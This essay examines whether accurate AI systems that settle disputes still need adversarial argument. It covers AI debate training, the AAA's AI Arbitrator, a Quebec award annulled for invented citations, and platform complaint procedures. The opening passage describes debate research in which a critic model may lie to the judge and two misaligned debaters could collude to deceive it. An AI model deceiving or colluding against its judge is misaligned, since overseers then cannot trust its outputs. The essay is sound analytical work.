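Debate training also differs from a court in what it produces. After training, developers keep the generator's ability to answer and discard the verdicts, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind if the critic lies, as long as the generator learns to give correct answers. If a dishonest critic persuades the judge to reject a good solution, the generator misses one reward, whereas a contractor whose good claim is rejected because the homeowner lied loses the $3,000 she owes him. A result like that of Wells and others, in which the answers improve while the judge gets worse,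 might be acceptable in training but would do serious harm in court.

Courts have an advantage over AI debate when it comes to collusion. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two AI debaters could collude to fool the judge if the systems were already misaligned. The homeowner and the contractor have little reason to collude, because each loses what the other gains.

Debate training also complicates the second premise of the redundancy argument, that the judge reaches correct decisions without advocacy. A court might one day use a model that learned to decide contract disputes by defending its decisions against a critic, and that now decides them alone. The premise would be true in the homeowner's case, since nobody argued before the model decided. But part of the model's accuracy might come from the thousands of arguments in its training. If so, the court could do without advocates only because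 the developer had used adversarial argument to train the model.

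## How AI systems that settle disputes use argument

An AI system already handles disputes much like the one over the kitchen. In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker, instead of a court, settle their dispute, and the decision is called an award. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs such proceedings, launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided only on documents. Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first AI tool that a major arbitration body has used to generate awards. A human arbitrator reviews and signs each award.

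### The AAA's arbitrator, stage by stage

Suppose the contractor takes his $3,000 claim to the AAA. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the case would go like this:

1. The contractor files his claim and pays $2,500. The homeowner has 10 business days to agree to the AI process. If she refuses, he gets his money back, and the case moves to an ordinary AAA arbitration if their contract provides for one.
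2. He submits his evidence and arguments, she responds, and he replies. Each step has a deadline of 10 business days.
3. The system summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and both sides comment on the summaries.
4. The system drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs it.

The whole process takes about nine weeks, plus the time for comments. It is a fairly pure adversarial process because the system and the human arbitrator may consider only what the parties submit. The rules include no stage where either of them questions the parties or orders the contractor to hand over his log.

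| Stage | Who can correct the other side | Who can correct the system |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | The homeowner once, the contractor once | Nobody |
| Summaries | Both, in their comments | Both |
| Analysis and draft award | Nobody | The human arbitrator |
| After the award | Nobody | Either party, for clerical or calculation errors only |

The contractor replies last on his own claim, and he may include new evidence. If he saves the "OK, that works" message for that reply, the homeowner has no scheduled chance to explain that she was writing about the tiles. She could say so when she comments on the summaries, but it is unclear under the rules whether that would count as part of her submissions. Allowing her a short extra reply, limited to the new evidence, would solve this.

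The most unusual part is that the parties check the system's summaries of their arguments. Bridget McCormack, president of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), told LawNext in *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025) that parties often feel the decision-maker missed their most important arguments. An accurate summary shows them that the system has registered what they said. The check also lets them correct mistakes, and the AAA's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) describes the parties as the "first level of human oversight".

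But the parties never see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, according to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's current guide to the service. A timeline could list all three kitchen messages correctly while the analysis treats "OK, that works" as a reply to the wrong one. The homeowner would approve the timeline and learn of the mistake only from the final award, when it is too late to argue.

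That leaves the human arbitrator to catch it. According to the AAA's guide, the arbitrator edits the system's summaries of the key issues and comments on its analysis before the system drafts the award. Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator* says this review protects the parties only if arbitrators examine the underlying documents themselves. Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators* adds that parties would want to know whether the human confirmed or overturned the system's decision. Without that information, outsiders can't distinguish careful review from routine approval.

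Few people seem to have used the service in its first months. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the service had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has since opened it to commercial disputes, but its guide in early December 2026 did not give the number of awards. The guide advertises "early results" of 20–25% faster decisions and savings of at least 35%. The AAA had published the same figures in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* before the launch, as the results of early testing, so they are not good evidence about real cases.

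Two arbitration lawyers write in Law360 (2025) that the AAA trained the system on about 1,400 earlier documents-only cases and refined it with expert-labelled examples. This should make it good at agreeing with past arbitrators, which is only one kind of accuracy. The AAA considers it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex facts. The homeowner's brother could send a written statement, but nobody could question him about it.

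### Practising on the arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) also sells a Resolution Simulator, which gives a party a non-binding simulated decision based only on the case that party uploads. The association's *The AAA AI Arbitrator* presents the simulator as a tool for planning and settlement, separate from the arbitration.

The contractor can learn less from a simulated win than he might think, because the simulator has no information about the tiles. The simulator may be more useful to him as practice. Dechert explains that it uses the same AI reasoning as the arbitrator, and suggests that parties test their submissions on it. Dechert also advises writing with "AI readability in mind", using clear headings and concise statements.

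Clear headings do no harm, but a contractor with a dispute every month could test ten versions of each claim and learn which phrases win. The homeowner might never have heard of the simulator. This is a mild form of a problem in AI debate training, where a system that can practise against a judge finds the judge's weaknesses. The homeowner's reply and the human review offer some protection, and the AAA could add more by limiting how many times a party may run the same dispute through the simulator.

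One-sided hearings can happen in the arbitration too. If the contractor files nothing and the homeowner has made no counterclaim, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) closes the case. But if he files his evidence and she never responds, the case goes ahead without her side. Since an update described in the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* (2026), the platform has flagged missing material for the human arbitrator. This helps the arbitrator notice that the homeowner's account is missing, but the arbitrator still doesn't know what she would have said.

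### An award annulled for its invented authorities

Once an arbitrator has signed an award, the loser can rarely challenge it for being wrong. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award even though it agreed with the arbitrator's main legal conclusion.

Osman, a company that provided accommodation and care for adults, wanted about C$1.2 million in back payments from a public health authority. Its contract required written notice of any disagreement within 90 days. ARIHQ, the association representing Osman, sent the notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay, so the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late.

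Gowling WLG reports that the arbitrator's legal analysis cited five nonexistent sources: three court cases, an academic article and an arbitration award. It also cited a real tribunal decision that did not support his point. According to Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, the parties had supplied the only other authorities in the award.

Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the 90-day limit was illegal because Quebec law sets a three-year period that contracts can't shorten. The court replied that an arbitrator's error of law is no reason to annul an award, and that the 90-day limit was valid anyway. But it accepted their second argument, that the arbitrator had handed part of his job to AI.

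According to the court, the arbitrator could use researchers or translators, but could not let something else take over the reasoning. The parties had chosen him and were entitled to his own decision. Written reasons show that the decision-maker has considered the issues. An arbitrator must also keep deliberations secret, so that the award expresses his own opinion.

#### Whether an accurate award would survive

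By the court's reasoning, if an arbitrator secretly lets a highly accurate AI system write an award, the parties haven't received the decision they bargained for, even if every authority in it is real. If the homeowner chose an arbitrator who had spent 20 years in the building trade, she did not agree to a decision by somebody else, even an excellent one.

She would probably still lose a challenge. The court said that a breach must be serious and that judges should consider whether it affected the result. In ARIHQ's case, an arbitrator who checked the invented authorities might have changed his mind. That argument fails if the authorities are real and the decision is right. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* concludes that AI drafting would not by itself have justified annulment if the arbitrator had verified the sources.

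A party to an arbitration might not even find out that the arbitrator relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect this when there are no obvious mistakes, such as invented cases. A better system makes fewer of these mistakes, so the rule against delegating to it becomes harder to enforce. Accuracy can therefore weaken a procedural right without anyone deciding to abolish it.

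Arbitration Matters expects little room for annulment if the parties agree to an AI decision-maker in advance. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* similarly says consent can reduce the risk that a party accuses the arbitrators of exceeding their powers. But AAA parties agree specifically to an AI draft that a human reviews, so a human arbitrator who signs the draft unread breaks the agreement, even if the draft is correct. Lawyers writing in Law360 expect future challenges to focus partly on whether the human used independent judgment.

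The parties in ARIHQ could have prevented the problem if the arbitrator had shown them his authorities before deciding. Either side's lawyers would have searched for the cases and found nothing. An accurate AI judge should seldom invent a case, but it may still cite one that a later court has overruled or that concerns a different kind of contract. Giving each side two days to comment on any authority that neither had cited would be a small burden, and it would let them point out such errors while the judge can still correct them.

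### Refunds, reports and removed posts

Most people are more likely to have a dispute on an online platform than in arbitration. Platforms' dispute procedures vary in how much each side can say to the other.

In a refund dispute, the two sides usually exchange at least a few messages. On eBay, for instance, a seller generally has three business days to deal with a return request before the buyer can ask the company to decide. The company then has the listing, the messages, the tracking record and any photographs.

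Abuse reports tend to involve less exchange between the parties. One user reports another for harassment, and a moderator or an automated system decides. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* describes this process as inquisitorial because moderators lead the search for evidence. It proposes letting users collect and present more of the evidence themselves, with tools to show that it is authentic.

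A full adversarial exchange could be dangerous here. A woman who reports a stalker may not want him to read her statement, and he could use his replies to continue the harassment. But an innocent man can't answer an accusation he knows nothing about. The platform could tell him which messages led to the complaint without revealing the rest of her statement, much as the British judges wanted AF to know enough about the secret evidence to answer it.

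When a platform removes a post, the dispute is formally between the user and the platform, although another user's report may have started it.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users two ways to challenge a platform's decision about content or accounts. Small companies are mostly exempt.

Article 20 requires platforms to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. A user can complain when a platform removes a post, makes it less visible, suspends an account or stops the user from earning money. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform may use a fully automated system for the first decision, but it can't decide the complaint solely by automated means, and qualified staff have to supervise how complaints are decided.

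Article 21 lets users take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The body normally has 90 days to decide, and the user pays little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The body cannot force the platform to comply.

According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems since 2024, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. The outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. The Commission counted just over 1,800 about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and the bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

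These figures show that complaints can uncover tens of millions of decisions that platforms no longer defend. The 30% and 52% figures don't apply to all decisions, because people complain mainly when they think they have a good case. But a system that was right 99% of the time could still need a complaints process if it made billions of decisions.

Article 20 also puts human reviewers where they are most likely to be useful, since complaints concentrate the doubtful cases.

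The Act does less for disputes between two users. If one user reports another's post, each can complain to the platform, but Article 20 doesn't require it to let them answer each other. A disagreement about a refund falls outside both articles unless the platform also takes a step such as removing the seller's listing or suspending an account.

### When models judge between users or their agents

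Some newer systems let language models alone decide disputes between two parties. GenLayer, a blockchain project, is designed for agreements that ordinary software can't interpret, including those between AI agents that trade on behalf of people. A dispute goes to several computers, each connected to a language model. One proposes a decision and the others vote on whether to accept it. A party who disagrees can put up money to appeal, and the case then goes to a larger group of computers.

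This kind of appeal adds judges but no new facts. If the first group didn't know about the homeowner's brother, a group twice the size won't know about him either. An appeal that also let the loser explain what the first group had missed would probably find more errors.

AI agents can make some disputes easier to settle by keeping better records. In 2025, Google announced a payment standard for agents, under which users digitally sign a record of what they have authorised an agent to buy. If the homeowner and the contractor had used something similar, a signed order would have settled whether she ordered the rewiring, but not whether he did the work properly.

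AI agents may also argue for their users. An agent could write the homeowner's reply in seconds, but it could include the loud bang in the kitchen only if she mentioned it.

### A cracked lamp under three procedures

A buyer pays $120 for a second-hand ceramic lamp through an online marketplace. It arrives cracked, and she asks for a refund. The seller says it was intact when he posted it. This example compares how a highly accurate AI system might decide the dispute under three procedures.

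In the first, the system decides from the file, which contains the listing, the buyer's complaint, her photograph of the crack and the tracking record. It grants the refund. The system has in effect heard only one side, even though the process looks neutral, because the seller has had no chance to answer the complaint.

In the second, each side may send one written reply. The seller sends a photograph of the undamaged lamp beside the addressed box, which suggests that the buyer broke it. She replies that he had wrapped it in a single sheet of newspaper, and she sends a picture of the packaging. The marketplace's rules make sellers responsible for poor packing, so she gets her refund. If the system had stopped after the seller's reply, it would have wrongly denied the refund.

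In the third, both sides can keep answering, and the loser can appeal. The seller claims he used two boxes with padding between them and the buyer has shown only the inner one. The system checks the carrier's measurements and finds that the parcel was too small for a second box. The extra round settled a real doubt, but the system could have checked the measurements without it, as soon as packing became an issue.

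Now suppose the marketplace has 10,000 disputes like this (all the numbers in this example are invented). In 80% of them, the file contains everything important and the system is right 99% of the time. In the other 20%, one side has a decisive fact that is missing from the file, and the system is right half the time without it. Replies cost $4 per dispute in people's time, a full exchange costs $20, and an appeal costs another $15. People appeal half of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, and the reviewer is right 95% of the time.

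| | File only | One reply each | Full exchange with appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost per dispute | $0 | $4 | About $21 |
| Missing fact comes out | Never | 70% of the time | 85% of the time |
| Chance to answer the other side | None for the seller | Once each | Several times |
| Who outside the company can catch an error | Nobody | The other party, before the decision | The other party before it, the loser after it |
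| Wrong decisions per 10,000 | 1,080 | 394 | 154 |

The first reply prevents 686 wrong decisions at about $58 each, less than half the price of the lamp. Moving from one reply to a full exchange with an appeal prevents another 240, but at about $700 each.

Most of that extra cost comes from the longer exchange, which everyone has to go through, whereas an appeal affects only the people who ask for it. If the marketplace kept the single reply and added an appeal, wrong decisions would fall from 394 to about 231, at roughly $62 for each one prevented. Moving from there to a full exchange would cost about $2,000 for each additional error prevented. Even if AI agents made replies and exchanges ten times cheaper, that figure would be about $195, still more than the lamp is worth.

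The best procedure therefore depends on what is at stake. The same full exchange could be worthwhile in a dispute over a $5,000 painting, or if losing barred the seller from trading on the site. The case for it would also be stronger if long exchanges brought out missing facts more often than the example assumes.

Fake photographs are one reason an accurate AI system might still need to hear from both sides. In 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Airbnb host had claimed more than £12,000 from a guest for damage to a New York flat. Airbnb initially told her to pay £5,314. She denied causing the damage and pointed out that two photographs of the same coffee table showed different cracks, which suggested that someone had altered them. Airbnb reversed its decision after she appealed and the newspaper asked about the case. The guest had good reason to look closely because she had been in the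 flat and knew the pictures couldn't be right, though a good AI system might have noticed the discrepancy by itself.

### The operator's own interest

The company running the marketplace has an interest in who wins, though we have so far assumed that it wants only to reach the right decision. If the company pays for refunds itself, it saves money by refusing them. If the seller pays, the company can please buyers by granting them.

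The Chinese online marketplace Pinduoduo let many dissatisfied buyers get refunds without returning the goods, and its largest rivals copied the policy. Buyers liked it, but sellers complained that people were abusing it to get free products. The platforms moved to drop the policy in 2025 under pressure from regulators.

An AI system could apply a policy like that with 99% accuracy by the company's standard and still treat sellers unfairly. Letting sellers reply would help if the system had the facts wrong, but not if the rule itself favoured buyers, because the system would apply the rule whatever the sellers argued.

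Someone outside the company has to be able to question the rule. The bodies under Article 21 can do something like this for moderation decisions. But a body might attract more business by siding with users, because users choose which body to go to and platforms pay the fees when users win. This is partly why the Act requires certified bodies to be impartial and independent.

The AAA has no stake in whether the homeowner pays, but it does face financial pressure. The $2,500 fee covers its administration and the human arbitrator's pay, so a long review reduces the savings the AAA advertises. A contractor who files a claim every month is also a more valuable customer than a homeowner who appears once. The rules let a party object to the human arbitrator for bias, in which case the AAA will appoint another, but they provide no similar objection to the AI system. Once the homeowner has agreed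 to the process, she can leave it only if the contractor agrees or the AAA decides that the case is unsuitable for it.

### Agreeing to be judged by a machine

Parties choose to use the AAA's process. A marketplace seller, by contrast, typically accepts the marketplace's dispute procedure along with thousands of words of other terms, and refusing means losing access to its customers. That is hard to treat as consent to an AI judge. But the AAA also lets parties agree before a dispute arises, so a homeowner could accept its process by signing a contractor's standard form.

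People can choose more sensibly once there is a dispute, because they know how much money is involved and whether the case depends on documents or on somebody's memory. But if both sides must agree at that point, a party who owes money can refuse in order to delay paying. The lack of AAA awards by March 2026 may reflect this kind of delay, distrust of AI, or the fact that few people had heard of the service.

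A marketplace could use the AI system for every dispute, so that neither side has a veto, and let the loser take larger disputes to an independent body. The body's decision would bind the company, which would pay the fee whenever the user won. Sellers still wouldn't really have chosen the AI system, but they could appeal larger disputes if it treated them badly.
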